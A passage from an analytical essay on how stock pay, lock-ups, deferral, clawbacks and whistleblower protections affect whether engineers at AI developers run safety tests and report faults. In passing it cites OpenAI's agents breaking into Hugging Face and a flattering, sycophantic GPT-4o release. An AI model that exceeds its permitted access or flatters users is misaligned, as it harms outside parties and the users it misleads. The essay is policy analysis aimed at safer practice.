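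Edmans and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Van Alfen, which found that vesting stock harmed companies' reputations in the markets where they sell their products. Of all the vesting research, this study comes closest to measuring the loss a director of an AI developer would worry about, but it too concerns chief executives.

### Why engineers may respond less

The effects are modest even for chief executives, who, unlike engineers, can cancel a research programme or buy another company. Suppose an engineer is about to sell $400,000 of stock, a tenth of her $4 million. If she launches a model before the sale and this adds 0.1%, or $1 billion, to the company's value, she makes an extra $400. The promotion she might earn by skipping the test is worth $200,000 to her on average. The amount she has at stake in the share price is too small to make her either careful or hasty.

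The people who set launch dates and publish forecasts are in a different position. A founder about to sell $280 million of stock would gain $280,000 from the same rise. Staff as a group can also put pressure on leaders before a sale, just as they can when a board wants to delay a model. A board should therefore check executives' decisions around sale dates most closely. With engineers, it should worry more about how much stock they still own after a sale.

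### Tender offers

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. They were paid nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

In August 2026, after the break-in had become public, OpenAI bought back shares from employees at March's valuation. If the break-in had lowered the company's true value, the employees who sold avoided that loss on those shares. A company can reduce this problem by postponing a tender offer after a serious incident, or by asking outside investors to set the price once they know the facts.

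Anthropic's employees held on to shares ahead of its listing, so a sale at a $350 billion valuation fell short of the $6 billion investors had sought, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Ben's Bites' *Sources*. Anthropic's valuation had at least tripled by the time it listed.

This shows that some employees will keep stock when no rule requires it. But they were waiting for a better price a few months later, which is different from caring about the company's reputation in three years' time. Waiting may even have strengthened their interest in making the company look good at its listing, since they had more stock left to sell.

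### Anthropic's staged lock-up

A traditional lock-up ends all at once after 180 days. Anthropic instead releases shares in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes these stages, based on the final prospectus.

| Date | Shares that may go on sale |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
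| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |
| In stages after later results, over roughly a year | The rest |

The shares released on the first day belonged to current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. An earlier version of the filing limited first-day sales to 10% of this group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If the final limit was the same, the group holds about 3.15 billion shares, options and RSUs. That is about 350 million more than the options and RSUs alone, so the total probably includes many of the shares that the $232 billion estimate left out.

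The releases from December to February also cover business partners' Class N shares, so the totals do not show how much an engineer can sell on each date.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about $280 million of stock in the offering itself, at $83 a share, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). If a founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, that was 1.4% of it. A later scandal could still lower the value of nearly all their stock, but $280 million is enough to make a person financially secure.

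Spreading sales over many dates reduces the incentive to raise the share price on any one of them. If staff could sell everything on a single day, they and their leaders would have a strong reason to delay bad news until the next day. Anthropic's schedule still has one very large release of shares, just after the annual results. Executives who want a high price for that sale have a reason to make the results and forecasts look good. But investors are unusually well informed just after results, so this is one of the fairest times for employees to sell to them.

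An outside assessor could compare the launches, waived tests and delayed announcements in the weeks before shares vest or can be sold with those at other times. A cluster before the annual results would need careful interpretation, because companies often hurry to finish projects by the end of the year anyway.

When SpaceX listed in June 2026, it raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so it sold about 4% of the company. Anthropic's offering was larger relative to the company's size, at about 8.4% of its existing shares after the banks used their option to buy more. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that Anthropic was planning to let existing holders sell in the offering and was considering longer lock-ups than usual.

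An engineer who came from xAI could keep all her SpaceX stock after the listing and still lose little if an AI model had a fault, because the share price depends largely on rockets and satellites.

### How much an engineer can sell in 18 months

Suppose an engineer at a newly listed company skips a test on the day of the listing, and the harm comes to light 18 months later. By then a lock-up like Anthropic's would have ended, so she could have sold all her vested shares. The table assumes a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, a constant share price, no later grants, and the same chance and size of scandal as before.

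| Engineer's position when she skips the test | Fraction she could sell before the harm appears | Stock still exposed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant already fully vested | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| Nine months into the grant | 56% | $1.75 million | about $440 |
| First day in the job | 37.5% | $2.5 million | about $625 |
| First day in the job, at an unlisted company | 6% | $3.75 million | about $940 |

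In the last row, the company holds one tender offer after a year and lets employees sell a quarter of their vested stock. Being unable to sell ties far more of her wealth to the company's reputation than the lock-up does. In every row, she would still gain from skipping the test, because each loss is well below $200,000.

The longest-serving engineers may have the most influence over a launch, but they have the least at stake if they sell their shares as soon as they can. New engineers have more at stake but often less influence. Regular top-up grants for senior engineers would help correct this mismatch.

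A lock-up protects better against harm that appears quickly. If a scandal broke in early December 2026, an Anthropic employee would have been able to sell only about a tenth of her stock by then. Companies and their banks use lock-ups mainly to stop heavy selling from pushing down the share price, so it isn't surprising that they last for months while reputational harm can take years to appear.

### Preset selling plans

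Once employees can sell, the day they choose can greatly affect how much they receive. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $82.79 on 25 November and $111.78 on 2 December, a rise of 35% in a week. For somebody selling a tenth of a $44 million stake, the difference is about $1.5 million. Employees may also know about an unreleased model or an undisclosed fault, and trading on that knowledge is illegal.

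A preset selling plan deals with this by fixing the dates, amounts and prices of future sales while the employee has no inside information. Americans call it a 10b5-1 plan, after the rule that allows it. The rule also requires a wait before the first sale, which the website IPO Hub gives as 30 days for ordinary employees and 90 days for officers and directors.

In July 2026 Anthropic was considering making all its employees sell shares through preset plans. *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* (董) relays a report by The Information that this would be almost unheard of at a large listed company. Only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through preset plans. Most companies let ordinary staff sell when they like in the few weeks after each set of results.

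Apart from spreading out sales, Anthropic's main reasons for the idea were to avoid accusations of insider trading and to keep sharing information freely with its staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives employees a long talk twice a month and often writes frankly to them on Slack. The more employees know about the company, the harder it is for them to trade safely. In return for that openness, they would no longer choose when or how much to sell.

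Anthropic had not made a final decision in July, and coverage of the listing's terms mentions release dates but no such requirement. Its first annual report should show whether there is one, because American listed companies have to attach their insider-trading policies.

Such plans could also help with reputational risk, because an engineer who learns of a serious fault in her own model could not rush to sell before others found out. If her plan sold 5% of a fully vested $4 million holding each quarter, she would still have $2.8 million of it after 18 months.

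But the benefit comes from selling slowly, and a plan can just as well schedule every sale for the first permitted day. Fixed sale dates also let executives know exactly when a high price will help them, as vesting dates do. A board that wants plans to lengthen employees' horizons would have to limit how much employees can sell under each plan in a quarter, in effect making them hold their shares for longer.

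### What happens to staff after a listing

Shai Bernstein studied how going public affects a company's inventors in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). Companies that go public differ from those that stay private, so he compared companies that completed a listing with others that filed and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls soon after they file. Bernstein used these market movements to separate the effect of the listing from differences between the companies.

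After listing, the companies produced about as many patents as before, but the quality of the inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%. Skilled inventors left, and the inventors who stayed produced less influential work. The companies kept innovating, but they did so partly by hiring new inventors and buying more inventions from outside.

Bernstein's results do not show whether engineers became less careful. An inventor may leave because she is rich, because the work has become duller, or because managers now want results that investors can understand. Departures still matter for reputational risk because the company loses people who know where a model's faults are likely to be.

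It is too early to see such an effect at Anthropic, which listed only 16 days before 5 December. Palazzolo asked on the morning of the listing, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, whether newly rich staff would leave. 新浪网's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) reports a rumour that an engineer is joining OpenAI, but he had left Anthropic in October, before the listing. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a split between Anthropic and the AI safety movement that helped to create it. If employees share the movement's objections, some may leave for reasons unrelated to money.

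Most staff also have a lot to lose by leaving soon. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If first grants vest evenly over four years, at least half the staff have about 80% or more of their first grant still unvested.

Any early wave of departures is therefore more likely to come from the longest-serving employees, who have more vested stock and know the older models best. Anthropic could check for this by comparing resignations after each share release among people at the same level who had different amounts of stock to sell. If those with the most to sell left more often only after the large share release that follows the annual results, being able to sell would be a likely cause. If people left at the same rate however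 much they could sell, the company would need another explanation.

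## Adding deferred pay, clawbacks and safety targets

Requiring the engineer to wait longer to sell her stock would not be enough to make her run the privacy test. Even if she held all $4 million of it for life, she would expect to lose only $1,000 by skipping the test, and she would gain $200,000. The company can put more of her pay at risk by deferring it until her work can be judged, or by taking pay away if she is found to have skipped the test. It can also reward her for running the test.

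### Holding periods after vesting

Employees of listed companies can usually sell their stock as soon as it vests. Bebchuk and Fried (2009), in *Paying for Long-Term Performance*, argued that executives should have to wait longer. An executive's stock should vest once she has worked the year it pays for, so that she keeps it even if she resigns the next day. She should then have to hold it for a fixed period, perhaps ten years, except for the shares she must sell to pay the tax due at vesting.

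Some companies instead make executives hold shares until they leave. Citigroup, for example, required its most senior managers to keep 75% of the shares they received, after tax, while they remained in their posts. This gives an executive who thinks the shares are overpriced a reason to resign, and the most successful executives have the most to gain by leaving. An executive close to retirement also has less reason to consider the long term, because she will soon be able to sell all her shares. Companies can avoid both problems by setting a calendar date for each grant after which the shares can be sold.

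Other conditions that staff can influence create similar problems. Executives of banks that the American government rescued in the financial crisis could not sell certain shares until their bank had repaid the government. Bebchuk and Fried pointed out that this gave the executives a reason to repay early, even if doing so left the bank short of capital. Similarly, RSUs that vest only after a stock-market listing give an AI developer's staff a reason to want an early listing.

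An employee can get around a holding period by hedging, or buying a financial contract that pays out if the shares fall. Bebchuk and Fried propose that the pay contract ban hedging and that a third party hold a former executive's shares until she signs a statement that she has not hedged.

They also considered the objection that an executive would bear the risk of her successors' mistakes. They replied that all stock pay carries such risk, since only about 30% of the movement in a typical share price is specific to the company. That reply is less convincing for an engineer, whose own work accounts for almost none of the 30%. In her case, a holding period is useful mainly because the company can cancel shares in an escrow account far more easily than it can recover money she has spent.

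Few companies ask for anything near ten years. According to ISS's *Post-Vesting Holding Requirements*, American companies that have such a rule usually apply it to their top executives for one year, while many in Europe require two or three. (ISS advises investors on how to vote.)

### How long to wait

The longer a company waits before paying, the more it learns about how carefully an employee worked. But employees value late pay less, because they are impatient or need the money sooner. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) showed that the best payment date balances the extra information against this loss of value.

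The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cites an internal analysis by British bank regulators, which found that banks discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three.

Suppose faults at an AI developer surface at the same speed. The company promises to pay an engineer $1 million in cash at a later date, without interest, and will cancel the payment if a serious fault in her work surfaces before then. She values money 10% less for each year she has to wait.

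| Wait | Share of faults discovered by then | Value of the promise to her today | Average cost to her of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | under 50% | $729,000 | under $365,000 |
| 4 years | 70% | $656,000 | $459,000 |
| 7 years | at most 100% | $478,000 | at most $478,000 |

The fourth year makes the threat much stronger. Three more years add at most $19,000 to it but make the promise worth $178,000 less to an engineer who did nothing wrong. A longer wait would be justified for a more patient employee. The regulators' percentages also leave out undiscovered harm, so they probably overstate how quickly problems surface. An AI developer could calculate its own percentages from the time between each faulty decision and the discovery of the fault.

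Even the best waiting period does little to deter her from skipping the test, because skipping it leads to a scandal only once in 200 times. Deferring $1 million for four years would therefore cost her about $2,300 on average.

### When a regulator imposes the wait

After the financial crisis, regulators in many countries made banks defer bonuses. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) examines whether such rules make bankers more careful. In its model, bankers take too many risks because shareholders want them to. Shareholders want this because lenders expect the government to rescue the bank, which lets the bank borrow cheaply for risky projects. A rule that delays bonuses does not change what shareholders want, and they can respond by changing the size of the bonus or raising salaries.

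The rule makes incentive pay more expensive for shareholders, much as a tax would. Its effect on care depends on whether it adds more to the cost of encouraging care or to the cost of tolerating carelessness. If a banker has good offers elsewhere, those offers set the total value of her pay. Shareholders who want more care then have to make her bonus depend on a longer record without failures. Banks that want careful staff therefore already defer bonuses, so a moderate minimum deferral period raises costs only for banks that tolerate carelessness. If she has few other offers, a moderate rule can increase or reduce care, depending on how quickly failures reveal carelessness.

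In the model, requiring banks to delay bonuses for a very long time always leads bankers to take less care. A bank has to pay a larger bonus to get more care, and a larger bonus costs more to delay, so the rule adds the most cost for the banks that want the most care.

Moderate deferral works when employees have excellent offers elsewhere, as AI researchers do. However, the model is about people who can bring down a whole bank, and few engineers have that much influence over an AI developer. It is also about compulsory rules, whereas a board that wants its staff to take more care can set its own waiting period and has no reason to get around it.

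If shareholders themselves want hasty launches, deferring employees' pay does not address the cause. Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make a bank's shareholders put up more of their own money, so that they lose more when a risk turns out badly. A law that made an AI developer pay for harm to outsiders would have a similar effect.

### British bankers' bonuses

Britain loosened its rules on deferring bankers' bonuses in October 2025. Until then, the best-paid senior bankers waited up to eight years for their full bonus, as the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) explains. The minimum wait is now four years, and banks can pay senior managers a first instalment after one year instead of three.

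Banks can also defer less. They used to have to hold back £600,000 of a £1 million bonus. They now have to hold back 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, which comes to £468,000.

Paying in instalments weakens the rule further. If a bank pays the £468,000 in four equal yearly parts, the average wait is two and a half years. After the third payment, the bank can cancel only the remaining £117,000, although by the regulators' figures more than half of bad outcomes have not yet been discovered.

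The regulators use other powers to cover the gap. They expect banks to freeze all unvested awards of anyone under investigation, and they let banks deduct a penalty from awards for a different year. British banks can also recover bonuses for seven to ten years in cases of severe failure (Hoffmann et al., 2021). An AI developer could copy the freeze in its own grant agreements, so that an engineer's stock does not vest while the company is investigating her conduct.

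Regulators loosened the rules partly to make Britain more attractive to banks and partly to reverse a shift from bonuses to fixed pay, which banks find harder to cut after a failure. Hoffmann and colleagues' theory predicts such a shift when regulators restrict bonuses, but Britain also capped bonuses until 2023, which would have had the same effect.

The rules cover only staff who can materially affect a bank's risks. At Barclays in 2020, that was 1,746 people. Banks now have to consider including their highest-paid 0.3% of staff. At Anthropic, that would be about 16 people, which might leave out a junior engineer who can waive a test. An AI developer would do better to choose staff by the decisions they can make.

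### What should trigger a clawback

A company that plans to take back pay has to decide what will cause it to do so. The trigger determines how much money it must put at risk:

*amount needed = gain from the shortcut ÷ added chance of losing the money*

Suppose the company claws back pay only after a scandal, and can trace the fault to the engineer half the time. Skipping the test raises the chance of a scandal by 0.5 percentage points, so it raises her chance of losing the money by 0.25 percentage points. To offset her $200,000 gain, the clawback would have to take $80 million, which she does not have. A clawback of all $4 million of her stock would cost her only $10,000 on average.

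Now suppose the company audits some launches soon after they happen and has a 20% chance of catching a skipped test, whether or not skipping it caused any harm. A $1 million penalty is then enough to deter her. If her $4 million grant vests evenly over four years, she has at least $1 million in unvested stock for the first three.

| Trigger | Added chance of the penalty | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
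| Scandal, traced to her half the time | 0.25% | $80 million |
| Scandal, always traced to her | 0.5% | $40 million |
| Audit that finds one skipped test in 20 | 5% | $4 million |
| Audit that finds one in five | 20% | $1 million |
| Audit that finds one in two | 50% | $400,000 |

Penalizing observable breaches of procedure therefore works much better than penalizing rare disasters. An audit can also catch a breach while the engineer responsible still works there and has stock to lose. Penalizing breaches is also fairer, since two engineers who skip the same test face the same penalty even if only one skipped test leads to a disaster.

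But audits make mistakes. If this one wrongly accused 2% of the engineers who had run the test, skipping the test would raise the chance of a penalty by only 18 percentage points, and the amount needed would rise to about $1.1 million. An honest engineer would then lose about $22,000 on average, so the company would have to give her a way to appeal and pay her more to accept the terms.

The company should penalise skipping a test only when the engineer lacks permission. Shareholders would rather do without some tests, including the second one in the earlier example, so an engineer should be able to get a written waiver for those.

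### Box-ticking and concealment

If the auditor checks only that a test took place, the engineer can run a one-day version that would find nothing. The penalty then leaves the risk unchanged, while the company's records look better. To prevent this, the auditor must repeat some of the tests or judge whether they suited the model. That takes scarce experts, though far fewer than supervising every launch would.

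Engineers can also prepare for an audit more easily if they know when it is coming. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a report on the company's computer security, concludes that protections last only if somebody checks them continuously instead of at intervals. An AI developer could at least audit randomly chosen launches without warning.

An audit of procedures can only catch failures to follow existing ones. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, so no employee could have lost pay for skipping one.

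A penalty also gives people a reason to hide what they did. Once the engineer has skipped the test, her expected loss from the audit is $200,000. If falsifying the log cut her chance of discovery from 20% to 5%, it would reduce that expected loss by $150,000. The company therefore needs a much heavier penalty for a false record than for a skipped test. It should also keep the penalty for confessing small. If she admits before the launch that she skipped the test, the company can still run it, and she loses only the credit for finishing early.

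### What American law requires and allows

The main American clawback rule would not apply to the skipped test because it covers only accounting errors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, adopted Rule 10D-1 in 2022. It requires listed companies to recover excess pay from their executives after correcting serious errors in the company's accounts. If an executive received a $1 million bonus for reaching a profit target, but would have received $700,000 on the corrected figures, she has to return $300,000, even if the error was not her fault. The rule covers the previous three financial years.

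Anthropic came under the rule when it listed, but OpenAI is still private. The rule covers only executive officers, not ordinary engineers, and it excludes stock that vests simply with time, as most engineers' RSUs do. A faulty model does not make a company's accounts wrong, so the rule would recover no pay even if the journalist's story took $50 billion off the company's value.

Companies can go further in their own contracts. Microsoft told shareholders in 2025 that its clawback policy for executives covers misconduct as well as corrected accounts. For a clawback to cover the engineer, her grant agreement would need to provide for it, define the breach and specify who decides whether she committed it.

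State wage law limits such agreements. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered, generally forbids employers to take back wages already paid. In 2009 the state's Supreme Court ruled in a case against Citigroup that an employee who resigned had not yet earned his unvested shares, so the company could keep them. Cancelling unvested stock is therefore legally safer than demanding money for shares an employee has sold.

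Under Bebchuk and Fried's plan, stock vests early and the employee then waits to sell it. If a Californian company cancelled the stock during that wait, she could argue that it was taking back her wages. A longer vesting period avoids that argument, but she then loses the stock if she resigns for an innocent reason.

### Pay and security at Microsoft

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and trains some of its own. It has linked pay to computer security, a narrower goal than the safety of its AI models, but its experience is useful because the link applies to both executives and ordinary staff.

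After state-backed hackers broke into its systems, the company promised in *Security above all else* (2024) to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress with its security plans. Quartz reported that the board's pay committee had added cybersecurity to the categories used to judge executives for the financial year that ended in June 2025.

The link between security and pay is weak for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Stock makes up 83% of his target pay, according to Microsoft, so his salary and cash bonus together make up 17%. Typically 70% of the bonus depends on financial targets, according to Quartz. All other factors in the bonus, including security, therefore determine at most about 5% of his target pay.

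The board rated Nadella's operational performance that year at 151.67% of target. A few months later, Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) described five of the company's 28 security objectives as nearly complete and none as finished. Both can be true, because the security programme runs for several years and may have been ahead of schedule. But the rating combines three categories, so shareholders cannot tell from it how well he did on security.

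His latest pay package is $90.6 million, about 6% less than the year before. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that his cash bonus was smaller because Xbox content revenue fell 5%, a reason unrelated to security.

The change for ordinary employees may matter more. Each now has a security goal that counts in their performance review, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. Microsoft says its head of personnel told staff that whenever security conflicts with another aim, the answer is "security above all else". Reviews influence promotions, so the goal could reduce what the engineer in the running example gains by skipping the test.

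By July 2026 Microsoft had met its targets for three objectives, nearly completed three more and made significant progress on twelve, according to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Sign-in methods that resist phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords, protected 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs. More than 99% of full-time employees had completed compulsory training.

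This is real progress, but pay may not have caused it. Microsoft also changed its engineering defaults and gave parts of the business their own security chiefs, and nobody knows what it would have achieved without the link to pay. The training figure is also easy to raise without making anyone more careful. The number of serious faults that outsiders find each year would be better evidence, if the company adjusted for how hard they looked.

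### Choosing a safety target

An AI developer that wanted to tie pay to safety would have to choose targets, and staff can meet most of the obvious ones without making a model safer.

| Target | How staff could meet it without reducing the risk |
|---|---|
| No serious incidents this year | Classify incidents as minor, or leave them out of the records |
| Many faults found before launch | Report trivial faults, or split one fault into several |
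| All required tests completed | Run the easiest version of each test |
| Faults fixed within a week | Close the report before checking that the repair works |

A team bonus for having no incidents is particularly risky because it can discourage employees from reporting them. If each of ten colleagues loses $100,000 when one of them records an incident, reporting it honestly costs the team $1 million.

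Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model suggests keeping such bonuses small when much of the job is hard to measure. A company can also make its measure harder to manipulate, for example by having another team choose and repeat the tests and by holding back part of the bonus until customers have used the AI model for a year.

Rewards cost more than penalties. If the company audits one launch in five, it could promise $1 million to every engineer whose audit shows she ran the test properly. That would give her the same incentive as the $1 million penalty, but cost an average of $200,000 per engineer per launch. The penalty costs little if everyone complies, but it makes the job less attractive, so the company would spend some of the saving on higher pay.

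### Competitors and outside pressure

An engineer with two offers of $4 million in stock will prefer the one that the company cannot take back, though the other need not be worth much less to her. On the earlier figures, an audit with few errors costs a careful engineer about $22,000, while deferring $1 million for four years makes it worth $344,000 less to her. A company that competes hard for staff can therefore afford quick audits more easily than long deferral.

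If the engineer expected a competitor to hire her and replace half of her lost stock, the penalty in the audit example would have to rise from $1 million to $2 million. AI developers that agreed on common terms to solve this would risk breaking American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors about pay.

An outside party could ask all AI developers for similar pay terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers themselves, to cover catastrophic accidents. Insurers can monitor their customers, require certain safety practices and refuse claims from those who break the terms. Trout's proposal is not about pay, but such an insurer could also ask how a developer pays the people who approve launches, and charge more if those people would lose nothing by skipping tests.

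Insurance has the same weaknesses as an internal audit. Trout notes that critics have found insurers who underpriced risks to win business, or who encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He does not expect the arrangement to emerge unless governments require a carefully designed form of insurance.

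## Keeping stock pay from discouraging employees who report problems

A company that audits only one launch in five also depends on employees to report the faults they come across. Employees paid in stock can lose money by doing so. News of a serious fault lowers the value of their shares, and if they lose their jobs or resign in order to speak, they forfeit any stock that has not vested.

### What a report costs the person who makes it

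Suppose the engineer has skipped the privacy test and, after customers start using the model, a colleague discovers that it reveals personal details. The engineer has $4 million of stock, half of it unvested. If the public finds out, the company's value will fall by 5% and she will lose $200,000. Before the launch, a scandal was unlikely, so skipping the test reduced the expected value of her stock by only $1,000. Her stock therefore gives her a much stronger incentive to hide the problem now than it gave her to run the test before the launch.

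Assume an outsider has a 50% chance of discovering the fault if the company does nothing, and a 10% chance if it repairs the model. The colleague keeps all her shares in the meantime.

| What she does | Average cost to her |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | $100,000 |
| Reports internally, with no risk of dismissal | $20,000 |
| Reports internally, with a 10% risk of dismissal | about $220,000 |
| Resigns and tells a journalist | $2.1 million |

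Reporting a problem internally saves her $80,000 on average in stock value, because it makes a scandal less likely. But if the chance of being dismissed in retaliation is above about 4%, she does better financially by saying nothing.

She may also delay reporting while a preset plan she adopted earlier sells her shares. Each month she waits, she has less to lose from a scandal, and the model keeps revealing strangers' personal details.

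Shareholders would normally want the internal report too, because they stand to lose $50 billion, but they have less reason to want a public one. If the victims are outsiders who may never trace the harm to the company, shareholders and staff can both gain financially from silence, and giving staff more stock strengthens their incentive to stay silent. A board that wants employees to protect the public therefore has to make reporting safe for them even when a report lowers the share price.

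### Evidence from companies accused of false accounts

The main evidence that stock keeps ordinary employees quiet comes from accounting research. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted their staff more options while breaking financial reporting rules. The sample was 784 shareholder class actions against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Posner, who writes about securities law for the law firm Cooley.

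| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a percentage of all shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the violation | 2.17 |
| Accused companies, during the violation | 2.49 |
| Accused companies, after its discovery | 1.67 |
| Comparable companies | 1.62 |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the violation | 1.37 |
| Accused companies without one, during the violation | 2.44 |

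Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one. (Both groups' averages are below the overall average of 2.49%, so they must come from a smaller sample.) Options that employees already held amounted to 6.14% of all shares at companies without a whistleblower, compared with 3.47% at companies with one.

Employees with stock options gain from false financial accounts as long as nobody exposes them. Call and colleagues concluded that companies use options to give employees a reason to stay quiet, but acknowledged that they could not observe why any employee had spoken up or kept silent. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects, and wanted further research to rule out other explanations.

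The figures partly support his doubts. The accused companies were already granting 2.17% before the violations began, so well over half of their gap with the comparable companies probably has nothing to do with hiding anything. Investors tend to sue after a steep fall in the share price, and Oyer and Schaefer found that companies with volatile shares give options more widely anyway. The type of business may also matter. Some of the whistleblowers sued on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Such suits are possible mainly at companies that deal with the government, which may use fewer options than software companies do.

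The study might also understate the effect, because it includes only companies whose alleged misconduct came to light. If options kept everybody at a company quiet for good, investors would have had nothing to sue over and the company would not be in the sample.

The link may be weaker for the kind of stock that AI developers grant. If a share trades at $100, an option to buy it at $90 is worth $10, and a 5% fall in the share price halves that. RSUs would lose only 5%, and Anthropic's options would lose little more because they behave almost like shares. But Anthropic's employees hold 16% of the company, far more than the 6.14% in the study. Nobody has tested whether AI engineers with more stock report fewer faults.

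### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who speak out can lose much more under a contract than from a fall in the share price. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign the exit agreement. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). By his own account, that was about 85% of his family's net worth. A scandal that took 5% off OpenAI's value would have cost him about $100,000, so the exit agreement made speaking out up to twenty times as expensive.

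OpenAI backed down within days of the press coverage. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the clause should not have been in its documents. He said he had not known about the clause, but Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and bore his signature. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

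The clause had an effect even if OpenAI never used it, because employees deciding whether to sign could not know that the company would back down. Those who signed would have had no reason to test it.

OpenAI could also hurt former employees without cancelling their equity. Its documents allowed it to exclude people from tender offers, and it had set a lower limit on sales by former employees than by current ones. In June 2024 it promised to treat both groups alike, and former employees took part in the October 2025 sale.

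These public promises concerned OpenAI's old profit participation units and may not bind the company on the new stock. An employee who leaves now should check that the agreement for the new stock contains the same protections.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and asked companies not to interfere with people's vested equity as punishment for criticism about risks. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

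### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 despite having unvested stock. He had been a researcher for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself while "gambling with our lives". He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and so no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

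The size of his grant is not public. On a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years with a six-month cliff, staying for those two months would have been worth $500,000. He would have reached the six-month mark in November, the month Anthropic listed.

Coxon still had a financial interest because he held equity in OpenAI. That equity might gain value from damage to Anthropic, a competitor, but his posts criticised OpenAI as well.

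The headline of Mills's article calls him a whistleblower, though he did not disclose a hidden fault. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would start to cut corners and skip steps in its oversight.

General warnings of this kind probably cost shareholders much less than news of a specific fault. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, as Nolan notes. Two serving employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Anthropic's staff can evidently say alarming things about AI in public and keep their jobs, but this doesn't show whether they would reveal that a particular model had failed a test.

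Some of the criticism of Coxon concerned his argument. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but found his account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) objected that Coxon had not explained how AI would wipe out humanity and was partly speaking outside his expertise. Marcus also argued that warnings of extinction attract investors and have made the leading AI companies richer. If so, an employee who gives such a warning may raise the value of her own stock.

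Other critics attacked Coxon personally. Marcus describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and an attempt, without real evidence, to portray him as a Democratic operative. An employee thinking of speaking publicly has to expect such attacks as well as the loss of her stock, and no change to her pay would prevent the attacks.

Employees who resign also give up influence. In November, Coxon told an audience at Stanford that AI companies talk about slowing down only to keep their employees from leaving en masse (Grayson 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, the companies pay attention to staff who might still leave. Coxon, who had already left, said he felt he was "still shouting into the wind".

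His case cannot show how often stock keeps people quiet, because employees who stay silent do not give interviews. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably left after their stock had vested. They may have waited for the money, or they may have taken years to become worried.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most specific American protection for employees of AI developers. It bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. A contract that cancelled an employee's stock because of a protected report would therefore probably be illegal.

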